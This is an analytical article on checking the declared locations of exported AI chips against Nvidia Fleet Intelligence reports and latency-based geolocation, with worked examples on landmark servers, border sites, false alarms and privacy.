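Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists the fields the file can contain for each machine: the GPUs' serial numbers, the city, country and coordinates, the public internet address, the result of the integrity check, and the dates when the machine joined and left the service. The file has no field for a round-trip time, a landmark server or a maximum distance. The coordinates in Nvidia's sample entry have four decimal places, which would locate a machine to within about 11 metres if they came from a measurement that precise.

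Nvidia's reference for the report doesn't explain how the service obtains the city and coordinates. Nvidia's *machineinfo* (2026) defines the machine record in an April 2026 version of the agent, and that record has no field for location. The same code looks up the machine's hosting provider from its public internet address. The coordinates could therefore plausibly come from an address lookup on Nvidia's side, but this is an inference.

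Nvidia may also estimate location from a timing measurement that the reports don't show. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relayed a Reuters report that the software times communication between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers to estimate where a GPU is. TechInformed, citing the same report, described the result as an estimate of the country. At that point, Nvidia had shown the feature to customers privately but had not formally confirmed that the software could locate its hardware. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 list no feature for measuring location by delay. Version 1.5 added measurements of network delay between the agent and the service, but Nvidia says they are for monitoring performance and troubleshooting.

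The GPU signs its configuration and Nvidia signs the file, but on the published evidence neither signature establishes where the chip is. If the service wrongly places a Johor machine in Singapore, the signed report will contain that error and the signature will still be valid.

The signature doesn't show that a report lists all of a customer's machines. A customer can restrict a report to certain dates, zones, groups or tags before downloading the signed version. If BIS receives a valid report on 1,000 machines, it can't conclude that the customer has only 1,000, or that a machine missing from the report has left the building. BIS would need a list of serial numbers from another source to see which machines the report omits.

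Even so, BIS would gain a lot from these reports because they put serial numbers, places and dates in one record, which export filings don't do. But until version 1.3, the software could show duplicate serial numbers for the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems, so an automatic comparison with a registry might have mistaken two chips for one.

Nvidia holds the data because it runs the service, and each customer can see the data for its own fleet. BIS appears to depend on the customer for a copy. Nvidia said in its announcement of 30 November that the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and did not mention sending data directly to the agency. If a signed report fails a check, Nvidia tells the person checking it to ask the customer for a fresh copy before concluding that the report is a forgery.

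Fleet Intelligence is closer to a true location attestation than it appears from its reports. The integrity results include a field for whether the GPU signed the challenge it was sent, so half of the protocol already exists on Blackwell chips. To complete it, Nvidia would have to time the reply at servers in known places and publish the times. The chip would also have to sign quickly. If collecting and signing the measurements took one second, the maximum distance between the chip and the server would be 100,000 km, more than twice the Earth's circumference. Having the chip sign a short message in a few milliseconds would work much better.

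The software covers over 100,000 GPUs so far. That number should grow under the new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States, although Nvidia's statement on Fleet Intelligence gives no deadline. The requirement doesn't apply to other buyers, such as a manufacturer or a university with its own servers. A shell company that resells its chips and disappears is unlikely to install the agent first.

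Honest sellers still have a reason to accept the tool. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. If enough suppliers do the same, a chip with no location record will look unusual.

### The dispute over feasibility

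In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its location-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's account of an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

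Both accounts come from interested parties, since the association represents companies that would have to build and pay for the system, and Foster wants the bill to pass. They may also be describing different tasks. The draft would accept inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, or ping-based signals from the chips. A company's attestation is its own statement, which is very different from a chip's signed reply. Inspections and company statements are plainly feasible, so the association's objection is persuasive only for ping-based signals.

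It was fairer to call that option untested than infeasible. Blackwell GPUs can already sign challenges, and any server can time a reply. In a 2024 paper, IAPS judged that a software-only version was feasible in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But the paper left open the question of where to place landmark servers, and nobody has shown that the whole system works across thousands of ordinary data centres. Fleet Intelligence shows only that Nvidia can collect location records from many GPUs whose owners cooperate, which is easier than putting limits on where a chip could be when its owner may not cooperate.

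Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and a chip could not connect until somebody had verified the licence.

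## When the two records agree, conflict or leave the question open

A regulator can compare a filing with a set of timed replies on a map. The declared site $s$ is a single point at this scale. The feasible region $F$ covers every place the chip could have replied from. The restricted destinations $R$ are the countries for which this chip would need permission but has none. No regulator has published a rule for comparing $s$, $F$ and $R$, but the simplest rule has three possible results.

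| Result | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | $s \in F$ and $F \cap R = \varnothing$ | The region contains the declared site and no restricted destination |
| Conflict | $s \notin F$ | The region excludes the declared site |
| Open | $s \in F$ and $F \cap R \neq \varnothing$ | The region contains both |

The records count as mismatched if they conflict or if they leave the question open. Agreement doesn't establish that the chip is at the declared site, because it could be elsewhere in the attested region.

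The rule needs one exception, for when the circles from several landmark servers have no point in common. The region is then empty and excludes every site on Earth, so software that applied the rule literally would report a conflict. The regulator should treat an empty region as a failed measurement and repeat it.

If the key is still in the chip and no signal travelled faster than the assumed speed, the region contains the chip's true location. This limits which results each chip can produce.

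| Where the chip really is | Possible results |
|---|---|
| At its declared site | Agree or open |
| In a restricted destination | Conflict or open |
| Somewhere else that is permitted | Any of the three |

A chip that attests accurately from its correctly declared site can't conflict with its filing, and a chip in China can't agree with a filing for Japan. But either chip can give a result that leaves the question open, and much of the difficulty in using these measurements comes from being unable to tell the two cases apart when that happens.

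The contents of $R$ depend on the chip's permission. The Johor chip is licensed only for Malaysia, so Singapore and Indonesia are restricted destinations for it, as is China. Its 2-millisecond reply agrees with the filing if BIS includes only China and other embargoed countries in $R$. If BIS also includes Singapore, the reply leaves the question open. A faster reply to the Singapore landmark server wouldn't help, because a circle around a server in Singapore always contains part of Singapore. For routine checks, a regulator would probably have to limit $R$ to the embargoed countries and deal with the neighbouring countries some other way.

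With a single landmark server, the result depends on the distance $a$ from the server to the declared site, the distance $b$ from the server to the nearest restricted territory, and the radius $r$ of the circle.

$$
\text{result} =
\begin{cases}
\text{conflict} & \text{if } r < a \\
\text{agree} & \text{if } a \le r < b \\
\text{open} & \text{if } r \ge a \text{ and } r \ge b
\end{cases}
$$

Agreement is possible only if $a$ is smaller than $b$, so the server has to be closer to the declared site than to any restricted country. IAPS uses roughly this condition to work out where landmark servers are needed. It expects several servers to be enough for each region far from China and Russia, such as South America or Australia, while a server in East Asia might cover only one large city or subregion. It estimates that the whole world would need several dozen servers at most.

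### A chip in Tokyo and a chip in Shanghai

Brass and Aarne's 2024 IAPS paper works through an example of two hypothetical chips, using real delays between data centres. A Japanese company buys both chips. It installs one in central Tokyo and resells the other to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. Suppose both filings list the Tokyo data centre as the installation site, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The paper's delays are one-way, so the round-trip times are twice as long.

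| | Chip in Tokyo | Chip in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| One-way time to Osaka | 4.665 ms | 24.24 ms |
| Round-trip time | 9.33 ms | 48.48 ms |
| Maximum distance from Osaka | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| True distance from Osaka (approximate) | 400 km | 1,360 km |
| Does the circle contain Tokyo? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the circle contain any of China? | No | Yes, most of it |

IAPS concludes that it is implausible that the first chip is in China, but that China can't be ruled out for the second, so the second warrants a closer look. Under the rule, the Tokyo chip's two records agree, with a reservation about North Korea, and the Shanghai chip's records leave the question open.

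The smuggled chip's measurement is consistent with its filing. Tokyo is well inside the 4,848 km circle, and a chip there with a very poor connection could have produced the same 48 milliseconds. The regulator learns only that the measurement doesn't show that a chip filed for Tokyo is outside China.

A better connection from Shanghai wouldn't have changed this. Even over a perfectly straight fibre, a signal takes 13.6 milliseconds to travel from Osaka to Shanghai and back, which gives a circle around Osaka with a radius of 1,360 km. Tokyo is 400 km from Osaka, so it would still be inside. A slower reply only widens the circle, so timing a Shanghai chip's replies from Osaka can never contradict a filing that places it in Tokyo.

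### The North Korea footnote

The reservation about the Tokyo chip comes from a footnote in the same paper. The 933 km circle crosses the Sea of Japan and covers much of North Korea's east coast, including the port of Wonsan, about 870 km from Osaka. North Korea is a restricted destination, so the rule, read strictly, leaves the Tokyo chip's result open.

IAPS calls North Korea a theoretically possible but extremely unlikely location. The country has so little connection to the global internet that a chip there would be unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds, and its traffic would have other odd features, such as a suspicious source address. This argument is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of networks rather than on the measured delay, so the result becomes "agree" only after someone has decided to rule out North Korea.

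The circle also includes a small part of Russia's Pacific coast near the port of Nakhodka, about 910 km from Osaka at the nearest point. IAPS names Russia as a restricted country elsewhere in the paper, though the footnote mentions only North Korea. A chip on that coast could respond in time only if the cable to Osaka were almost straight and the routers added almost no delay. The nearest corner of China, where its border meets those of Russia and North Korea, is about 955 km from Osaka and would have been inside the circle if the round trip had been 0.2 milliseconds longer.

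Choosing the signal speed also takes judgement. At the vacuum speed, a signal can travel 1,400 km in 4.665 milliseconds, and a circle of that radius contains Shanghai. A regulator who wanted to rule out a radio or satellite link on physical grounds alone would therefore have to call the Tokyo chip's result open. IAPS thinks such a link would take a smuggler a lot of effort and might not help, because converting the signal between fibre and radio takes time. It also tried the vacuum speed on real delays between landmark servers and concluded that the test would probably fail quite often for assets close to a server, perhaps more than half the time. At the fibre speed, "agree" means that the chip is outside China unless somebody has built an unusually fast link.

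Judgements like these are unavoidable, and a regulator should write them down before looking at results. A short list of places and links to disregard, with reasons, would show an owner or a court how BIS reached "agree". If officials decide case by case, they can turn almost any open result into agreement by dismissing as implausible the part of the circle that doesn't fit the declared site.

### What it takes to produce a conflict

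A landmark server can expose a diverted chip only if the server is closer to the chip's real location than to its declared site. The circle always reaches at least as far as the chip, so it also contains the declared site whenever that site is nearer to the server. The table applies this to a chip that is in Shanghai but declared in Tokyo, using approximate distances and the fibre speed.

| Landmark server | Distance to Tokyo | Distance to Shanghai | Fastest possible reply from Shanghai | Reply time below which Tokyo is excluded |
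|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | 400 km | 1,360 km | 13.6 ms | 4.0 ms |
| Seoul | 1,150 km | 870 km | 8.7 ms | 11.5 ms |
| Taipei | 2,100 km | 690 km | 6.9 ms | 21 ms |
| Shanghai | 1,760 km | under 50 km | under 0.5 ms | 17.6 ms |

Seoul appears to have almost 3 milliseconds to spare, but network delays can make it unusable. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, which is too slow to rule out any location. That is slightly longer than the average between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

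Taipei leaves more room for an indirect route. But if its traffic with Shanghai were as roundabout as Osaka's, a reply would take about 25 milliseconds and Tokyo would stay in the region. Measurements from Taipei would show a conflict only if the route were noticeably more direct.

A landmark server in Shanghai would easily settle the matter if the chip responded to it. But Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters or end users start the exchange with the nearest landmark server when BIS requests it, and a smuggler is unlikely to pick the one in Shanghai. IAPS also worries that people working for the Chinese military could take over landmark servers in China and report false times.

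Smugglers can avoid a conflict even when the server measuring the delay is well placed. They can hold back each reply until the circles are large enough to contain the declared site. IAPS points out that this becomes conspicuous over long distances. A chip in South Africa with a Canadian filing would need so much delay that the measurement would hardly locate it at all. Between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, a few milliseconds would be enough, and ordinary congestion can add as much.

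However, delay can't turn an open result into agreement, because only a fast reply can exclude China from the region, and a chip in China can't reply fast enough without breaking one of the assumptions about keys and signal speed. IAPS therefore suggests treating any chip that takes longer than a set number of milliseconds as possibly in a restricted location, whatever the explanation for the delay. For the Osaka server, the limit would be just over 9.5 milliseconds if China were the only concern.

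Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks would give BIS leads by flagging chips outside their intended locations. With delay measurements, most flags on smuggled chips would mean only that the chips could not be shown to be outside China, and some correctly declared chips would get the same flag.

### Site, country, or anywhere but China

People who propose location checks want to know different things. The White House AI Action Plan, as Transformer quotes it, aims to ensure that chips are "not in countries of concern". IAPS outlines a technical system to confirm that chips remain in permitted countries. CSET wants a report whenever a chip is outside its intended location. Avellar and Grunewald allow for several aims by referring to authorised "locations and/or jurisdictions".

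A regulator could be asking any of these:

- *The site question:* is the chip at its declared site?
- *The country question:* is it in the country where that site is?
- *The exclusion question:* is it outside every restricted destination?

If a chip is at its declared site, it is also in the declared country and, provided that country is permitted, outside the excluded ones. The reverse doesn't hold. A delay measurement usually answers the exclusion question first. It can confirm the country only if the whole region where the chip could be lies inside the declared country. It can never confirm the site, because telling apart two buildings 1 km from each other would take timing accurate to about a hundredth of a millisecond along the entire route.

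The Tokyo chip's 933 km circle contains Tokyo, thousands of buildings elsewhere in Japan and most of South Korea, including Seoul. If the Japanese company had quietly moved the chip to Seoul, a 9.33-millisecond reply to Osaka would still have been possible. The measurement therefore can't confirm the site or the country, but it does answer the exclusion question once North Korea and the strip of Russian coast are ruled out.

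This makes the measurement quite good for what the White House asked for but poor at checking an address. The delay can rule out a building but can't confirm that the chips are in it. When a permission covers one building, as it does for data centres with Validated End User status, BIS therefore needs other evidence that the chips are there, such as an inspector's reading of their serial numbers.

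Some systems that don't involve AI chips also start from a claimed location. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes Client Presence Verification, which tests where a web user claims to be. Three servers time their connections to the user's browser and use the delays to judge whether the user is inside the triangle between them. The size of the triangle sets the precision, so a triangle within one country can be used to check whether the user is in that country. *VerLoc* (2021), a system by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz for networks with no central operator, gives a yes or no on whether a machine is in its claimed area, such as a country, together with a confidence score. A low score is a sign of poor network conditions or an attack, and is close to an open result, with the same drawback that the cause can't be determined from the score alone.

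### How often each result occurs

Nobody has published counts of how often the two records agree, conflict or leave the question open for AI chips. The nearest evidence comes from *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018), in which Weinberg, Cho and colleagues checked the advertised locations of 2,269 VPN servers. A VPN server relays a customer's internet traffic so that it seems to come from somewhere else. Seven companies ran the servers and advertised them in 222 countries and territories, and one company's list included North Korea and Pitcairn Island.

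The researchers timed connections between the VPN servers and landmark machines and drew a region for each server. They called a company's claim credible if the region lay entirely within the claimed country, false if it lay entirely outside, and uncertain if it covered the claimed country and others.

| Finding | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 989 | 44% |
| Uncertain | 642 | 28% |
| False | 638 | 28% |

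These figures rely partly on evidence other than delays. One region covered parts of Chile and Argentina, for example, but its only data centres were in Chile, so the researchers placed the server there. They resolved 353 uncertain cases using lists of data centres and network records. With delays alone, about 995 servers, or 44%, would have been uncertain.

BIS should expect fewer outright contradictions than 28%. The VPN companies had little reason to interfere with the timing, and for 401 of their 638 false claims, the server wasn't on the claimed continent. A smuggler can declare a country close to the real destination and add delay if necessary.

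The share of open results is harder to apply to AI chips. Weinberg and colleagues checked whether servers were in the country claimed, so a Belgian claim was uncertain if the region covered both Belgium and Germany. An export regulator would count that result as agreement, because neither country is restricted. But the AI chips of most concern are in Southeast and East Asia, where landmark servers are sparser than in Europe and China is closer, so more results could be left open there.

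Weinberg and colleagues also compared their results with those of ICLab, a project that monitors internet censorship. ICLab's check looked only for contradictions. It accepted a claimed country unless a signal would have had to travel faster than 153 km per millisecond to get there and back in the measured time. This works against a company that falsely claims to have a server on Pitcairn Island, but it would be nearly useless against smuggling. A chip declared to be in Japan could never fail the check with the Osaka server, because the server is already in Japan and no reply could be too fast. The Shanghai chip would therefore pass, so a chip regulator has to keep results that leave the question open separate from those that show agreement.

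### A chip in the wrong permitted country

A chip's attested location can conflict with the filing even when no restricted country is involved. Suppose the Japanese company moves its Tokyo chip to a hall in Sydney and forgets to update the filing, and that the chip needs no licence for Australia. A landmark server in Sydney gets a reply from the chip in 4 milliseconds, so the chip is within 400 km of the server and can't be in Tokyo, which is 7,800 km away.

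| Chip and measurement | At the Tokyo site? | In Japan? | Outside every restricted destination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Tokyo, 933 km around Osaka | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, on the judgements above |
| In Shanghai, 4,848 km around Osaka | Possibly | Possibly | Unknown |
| In Sydney, 400 km around Sydney | No | No | Yes |

The Sydney chip has the worst result under the rule, but the same measurement shows that it is not in China. Its filing is wrong, though the cause may only be late paperwork, a mistyped serial number or a head-office address on the form. The Shanghai chip has a milder result, but it was smuggled. A regulator that ranked cases by how strongly the measurement contradicts the filing would wrongly put the Sydney chip first. It should record next to each result whether the measurement rules out China, so that whoever decides on an inquiry can see both.

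BIS might also never see the Sydney conflict, because the IAPS protocol would use only landmark servers within range of Tokyo. A reply from Sydney to Osaka takes at least 78 milliseconds, which would place the chip only within 7,800 km of Osaka, an area that includes Tokyo and all of China. The result would be open, and BIS could not use it to tell the misfiled chip from the smuggled one.

Weinberg and colleagues had a similar problem because they couldn't trust the claimed country when choosing landmarks. They first timed each server from three landmarks on every continent to find its continent, then from 25 more on that continent. BIS could do the same for any chip that gives an open result near its declared site. In the Sydney case, the owner would only have to let the extra servers through the firewall, and the first round would already point to Australia.

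## What country-level precision can and cannot show

A result is less likely to be inconclusive when the measurement narrows the chip's location to a smaller area. Published precision figures for delay measurements range from about 30 km to more than 3,000 km, but they come from very different tests and don't all describe the same quantity.

### How precise the method has been

IAPS takes its main figure from *VerLoc*, which it cites for accuracy within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks. IAPS reports similar precision in the United States for a related system, BFT-PoLoc. VerLoc's 80 landmarks were ordinary machines in the network that timed each other in random pairs, not trusted servers. In *VerLoc*, Kohls and Diaz first simulated 1,000 machines across 15 European countries, with delays based on real internet measurements. The median error was 103 km, and the system picked the right country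 92% of the time.

They then tried a prototype on Nym, an anonymity network with thousands of relay machines. For 943 machines in Europe, the median error fell to 60 km, but the mean was 178 km because a minority of the estimates were very far off. Kohls and Diaz had no independent record of where the machines were, so they measured error against the town each operator had declared. Some of the errors may therefore come from operators declaring the wrong town.

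Such declarations can be badly wrong. *Trust, But Verify, Operator-Reported Geolocation* (2024) used delays to check the stated locations of devices in RIPE Atlas, a worldwide internet measurement network. About half of the devices that failed the check were at least 1,000 miles (1,600 km) from where their operators said they were. Delays expose large errors much more easily than small ones, so this result doesn't show the size of a typical error. But the check left Lesotho and Eswatini with no devices, although researchers had believed each had at least one. A regulator that rents landmark servers should check their positions before relying on them.

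VerLoc's 60 km is the median distance between a machine's estimated location and its reported one, not the radius of a feasible region. Half the machines were further off than that. The estimate depends on typical signal speeds, and a smuggler can shift it by delaying replies. To rule out China, a regulator needs a maximum distance, which is usually much larger. For the Tokyo chip, the maximum distance from Osaka was 933 km.

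A newer figure from CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* puts accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, too coarse to tell nearby data centres apart reliably. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays the figure from the news site Tech Times and describes no experiment behind it. If 20 miles is a radius, the chip has to reply within 0.32 milliseconds, after the server subtracts whatever signing time it can safely assume. That would take a landmark server in the same city and a very direct connection.

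CSET still considers ping-based checks accurate enough to use. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only ping-based checks and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria.

None of these figures is known to come from AI chips in working data centres. The closest published test appears to be *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which timed connections to one rented cloud machine with a GPU. It got times from 30 of 48 measuring points, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That was enough to reject 9 of 11 decoy data centres around the world while accepting the true site, but a circle that size around Singapore would include Shenzhen. A network of landmark servers placed near likely sites should do better. How much better is still a guess, and IAPS says that accuracy in permitted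 countries needs empirical validation.

### The coverage condition

To *clear* a chip, a regulator has to rule out every restricted destination. Suppose a landmark server is next door to the declared site and the nearest restricted territory is $q$ km away. If the measurement leaves a circle of radius $r$, it can clear the chip only if

$$r < q.$$

So the site has to be farther from every restricted destination than the measurement's uncertainty radius. Most places on Earth meet this condition when the radius is 32 km, but almost nowhere in Southeast Asia does when it is 3,168 km.

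Most servers won't be next door. For a chip that is at its declared site, the radius has two parts, $r = a + h$. Here $a$ is the true distance from the server to the site, and $h$ is the extra distance that the chip could have been away because routers, bends in the cable and the signature used up time. The nearest restricted point is at most $a + q$ from the server, so the circle can exclude that point only if

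$$a + h < a + q, \quad \text{which means} \quad h < q.$$

This applies to every server, wherever it is. At the fibre speed, each wasted millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to $h$, so a site 100 km from a restricted border has room for less than 1 millisecond of wasted time. In IAPS's Tokyo example, which is based on real delays, the chip's reply to Osaka wasted about 5.3 milliseconds.

Adding landmark servers therefore can't clear a site unless at least one of them has a fast enough connection to it. The results in *VerLoc* also suggest that adding servers has limits, although its method makes best guesses. Its estimates improved a lot as the number of reference machines rose from 10 to 80 in simulation, but in the Nym test, the median error with 80 was within 0.5 km of the error with 40. For machines in Spain, at the edge of the network, the reference machines were all on one side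 in 95% of the failures to confirm the country, compared with about 20% in Romania, which is more central. Japan and Taiwan are more like Spain, with ocean on one side.

### Four sites near a border

In difficult cases, the distance that matters is to the nearest restricted territory, which can be much shorter than the distance between the two cities people usually use to describe the case. All distances here are approximate.

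| Declared site | Nearby city across the border | Nearest restricted territory | Round-trip time it can waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, if the licence excludes Malaysia | Kuala Lumpur, 300 km | Johor, at most 25 km | 0.25 ms |
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad, 125 km | Russian border, 65 km | 0.65 ms |
| Hanoi | Nanning, 330 km | Chinese border, 135 km | 1.35 ms |
| Seoul, if only China counts | Qingdao, 600 km | Tip of Shandong, 380 km | 3.8 ms |

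Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are both over 1,800 km from the nearest Chinese territory, so a chip in either city can delay its reply by about 18 milliseconds and still be shown to be outside China. With a server in each city, a regulator could also tell which of the two the chip is in, if the delay is less than about 3 milliseconds. But if a chip's licence covers only Singapore, even a 20-mile circle around any building there would reach Malaysia, just across the strait. A regulator that strictly required the whole circle to fall within Singapore would get a false alarm from practically every honest chip there, however many landmark servers it added.

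*Gdansk* would probably produce many false alarms as well. To avoid them, the chip, the building's network and the city's cables must together add less than 0.65 milliseconds of extra delay. A server in Gdansk with a direct connection to the data centre might stay within that limit. A server in Berlin has almost the same allowance in theory, because it is on the opposite side of Gdansk from the Russian border, but its signals cross another 400 km of public network, which can add more delay. Once the city has one good server, more would add little.

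*Seoul* needs one well-connected local server to rule out China, and false alarms should then be uncommon. The allowance based on the distance to Qingdao is too generous, because the tip of Shandong is closer. A reply with 5.3 milliseconds of excess delay, like the Tokyo chip's, would exclude Qingdao but not the tip of Shandong. North Korea is harder to rule out because it begins about 40 km from central Seoul, which allows for 0.4 milliseconds of excess delay. The extra servers that IAPS wants near this border will help only if their connections are almost perfect. Otherwise, every chip in Seoul will remain unresolved unless the regulator decides in advance to disregard North Korea, as IAPS did for Tokyo.

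*Hanoi* is the most difficult of the four because nobody could reasonably disregard China. The landmark server has to be in or very near the city. Ho Chi Minh City is about 1,140 km from Hanoi but less than 900 km from Hainan, a Chinese island province, so any circle around a server there that reaches Hanoi also reaches China. Da Nang has the same problem. Without a server in the north, every correctly declared chip in Hanoi would produce an open result, which counts as a false alarm if BIS reports it. Even with one, the result depends largely on whether the chip can reply with less than 1.35 milliseconds of waste.

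IAPS says the system needs to be precise to within tens to low hundreds of kilometres. That is about right on average, but the requirement varies by site. Precision of 200 km would be enough for Seoul if China is the only country of concern, but it would not be enough for Hanoi or Gdansk.

Cost shouldn't be the main obstacle to adding a few servers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chips' firmware. If the network had 50 servers, each would cost $50,000–250,000 a year, so adding one each for Gdansk, Seoul and Hanoi would cost $150,000–750,000 a year.

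### Moves within the same country

Coarse precision also causes the opposite error, a match when the chip has moved. A chip that goes to another building, owner or city in the same country still matches its filing at country level, so the match does not confirm the declared site.

Whether country-level precision is enough depends on the permission. In January 2025, BIS set a condition for validated end users, since rescinded, that concerned only whether chips had left the destination country. A country-level check would have suited that condition well, because a company could have moved a chip anywhere within the country without breaching it. Under the October 2024 data-centre terms, however, a chip in an unapproved hall nearby is a breach that a country-level check would not detect.

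A correct country-level result can hide a wrong filing, as the Johor case shows. Suppose the operator moves the server from Johor to its hall in Kuala Lumpur and doesn't update the filing. The landmark server in Kuala Lumpur now gets a reply in 1 millisecond, which puts the chip within 100 km. All land within that distance is in Malaysia, so the measurement confirms the country. It could never do that while the chip was in Johor, next to Singapore. But the declared site is 270 km from the landmark server, so the chip can't be there. If BIS recorded only "in Malaysia", it would mark the chip as compliant and discard the evidence that its filing is wrong.

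That evidence exists only because a landmark server is near the chip's new location. If the operator had moved the chip 20 km to another hall in Johor, the round trip would have changed by at most 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary variation could hide. The reply would look much the same if the operator had sold the server to a neighbour or if a reseller was about to ship it to China.

IAPS also suggests detecting moves by recording how long a chip normally takes to reply and looking for a sudden change. If the Johor chip's reply time to Singapore has been 2 milliseconds for months and then rises to 4, the chip may have moved to Kuala Lumpur. Its traffic may instead have switched to a longer cable, so IAPS treats such a change only as a reason to look further. The method doesn't need precise distances, but the regulator must keep the old reply times.

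### Who is using the chip

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* argues that a location means little without context. An American firm might be using a GPU in Singapore for ordinary cloud services, or a middleman linked to China might be using it to train models. Its replies to a landmark server would be the same in both cases.

This is correct, and better precision wouldn't change it. BIS handles remote use separately through the November rule, which Martin notes is of particular concern to Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore. A regulator would be seriously mistaken to treat a good location result as evidence of a lawful user.

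AI Frontiers gives the usual reply, that location checks help officials direct limited enforcement resources to suspicious cases. Suppose BIS has filings for 10,000 chips in Southeast Asia, and measurements show that 9,000 of them are outside China. Inspectors looking for smuggled chips can start with the other 1,000. But the check doesn't narrow the search for the remote access that Tech Policy Press describes, because a Chinese company could be using any of the 9,000 chips outside China.

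Inconclusive results also limit how far the search narrows. In Weinberg and colleagues' VPN survey, network delays alone left the location of about 44% of servers uncertain. At that rate, BIS would still have to consider 4,400 of 10,000 chips. The share could be lower for BIS, which would mostly need to rule out a few countries, whereas the survey was meant to identify the exact one.

CSET has used simulations to test the value of narrowing the search. Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET ran more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. Simulation results depend on assumptions about precision and smuggling, and Feldgoise said the checks still have serious limitations. CSET sees inspections as a supplement to these checks, especially for following up on leads. An inspector on site can also ask to see customer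 contracts, which can help identify who uses the chips.

### Privacy and coarse results

One advantage of low precision is that it reveals less about the owner. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, part of a campaign for the bill, argues that the check confirms only an approximate region and collects less data than companies already gather. Transformer also notes that pings don't reveal exact locations. The comparison with existing data collection seems fair, because a ping result needs only a chip's identity and a few time measurements, much less than Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence reports can contain.

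However, the argument is weaker when the regulator also has a filing. BIS would already know the street address of the Johor building, so a 200 km circle around Singapore wouldn't keep an honest operator's location secret from BIS. Repeated measurements would also give BIS information the filing lacks, such as when the chip is online.

Coarse results protect owners' privacy most when owners don't have to declare a site. In 2025, CNAS proposed location software that would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China. The owner wouldn't have to tell the US government which building the chip was in, or perhaps even which country. But nobody could then compare the chip's location with a declared site.

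In a scheme that uses filings, privacy depends mostly on who keeps the reply times. If BIS stored only a yes or no for each country, it would have no record of the Kuala Lumpur conflict or of the sudden changes in reply times that suggest a chip has moved. The organisation that runs the landmark servers could instead keep the times, compare them with the declared site, and give BIS the detailed record only during an inquiry.

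## How network latency produces false alarms

A chip at its declared site can still fail to confirm its location if its reply is slow. For a chip in Hanoi, an extra 1.35 milliseconds of delay is enough to extend the feasible region into China. Some causes of delay last a fraction of a second and others last for years, so they need different remedies.

### Where the time goes

Indirect routes can add the most delay. Internet providers hand traffic to each other where their contracts and cables allow, and two networks in the same city may connect only in another country. In an IAPS example, a message from Moscow to New York passes through Stockholm and Munich, then returns to Stockholm and goes on to Helsinki. Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart, but the message travels 11,050 km. If the reply takes the same route, the detour adds 35.5 milliseconds to the round trip and 3,550 km to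 the maximum distance. IAPS warns that in regions with less developed networks, providers may send even domestic traffic through a foreign country.

The oddest result in IAPS's 2024 paper is the average latency of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, about 40 times what a straight fibre would need. Seoul to Bratislava averages about 349 milliseconds, only four or five times the straight-fibre minimum. The paper doesn't explain the difference. China's internet filtering may be part of the reason, since IAPS elsewhere lists it as a likely cause of long delays and unexpected routes.

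*Congestion* occurs when messages reach a busy router and have to wait behind other traffic. The delay varies, and a message sent a moment later may not wait at all. The Seoul figures are averages, so they include any delay from congestion. A location check would use the shortest of about 20 measured times, which should be lower than the average, though it is unclear by how much.

A *private backbone* is a long-distance network that a cloud company or other large operator runs for its own use. Traffic can travel a long way on it before joining the public internet at a point that suits the company. IAPS therefore prefers landmark servers with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers. It also recommends renting landmarks from cloud companies to save money, which can conflict with that preference. According to Transformer, the demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used Google Cloud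 Run, a service for running programs on Google's machines. This is cheap and quick to set up, but the operators of a national network built the same way would have to check how Google's traffic reaches each data centre.

*Firewalls* usually prevent any reply, so the regulator can't estimate a distance. They can also lengthen the route, because some companies send all their traffic through one security gateway. If the London bank that leases out the Johor chips requires this, a reply to the landmark server in Singapore would travel about 21,800 km by way of London, and the round trip would take at least 218 milliseconds. The resulting circle would cover the whole Earth. A smuggler's relay can produce a similar delay, so the regulator can't tell from the timing alone which one caused it.

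*Slow hosts* add delay inside the building, because the host processor or the chip may be busy with a customer's work when the challenge arrives. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a system for checking where rented cloud machines are, separates the delay inside the cloud from the delay on the internet. It measures the internal delay by timing a ping to the machine's own public address, and the method assumes this delay is small if the machine's location was declared honestly. A similar test could help a chip owner find out why replies are slow. But a regulator couldn't safely subtract the internal delay from the round-trip time, because the owner controls the host and could exaggerate the delay to shrink the circle of possible locations.

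### A detour through Hong Kong

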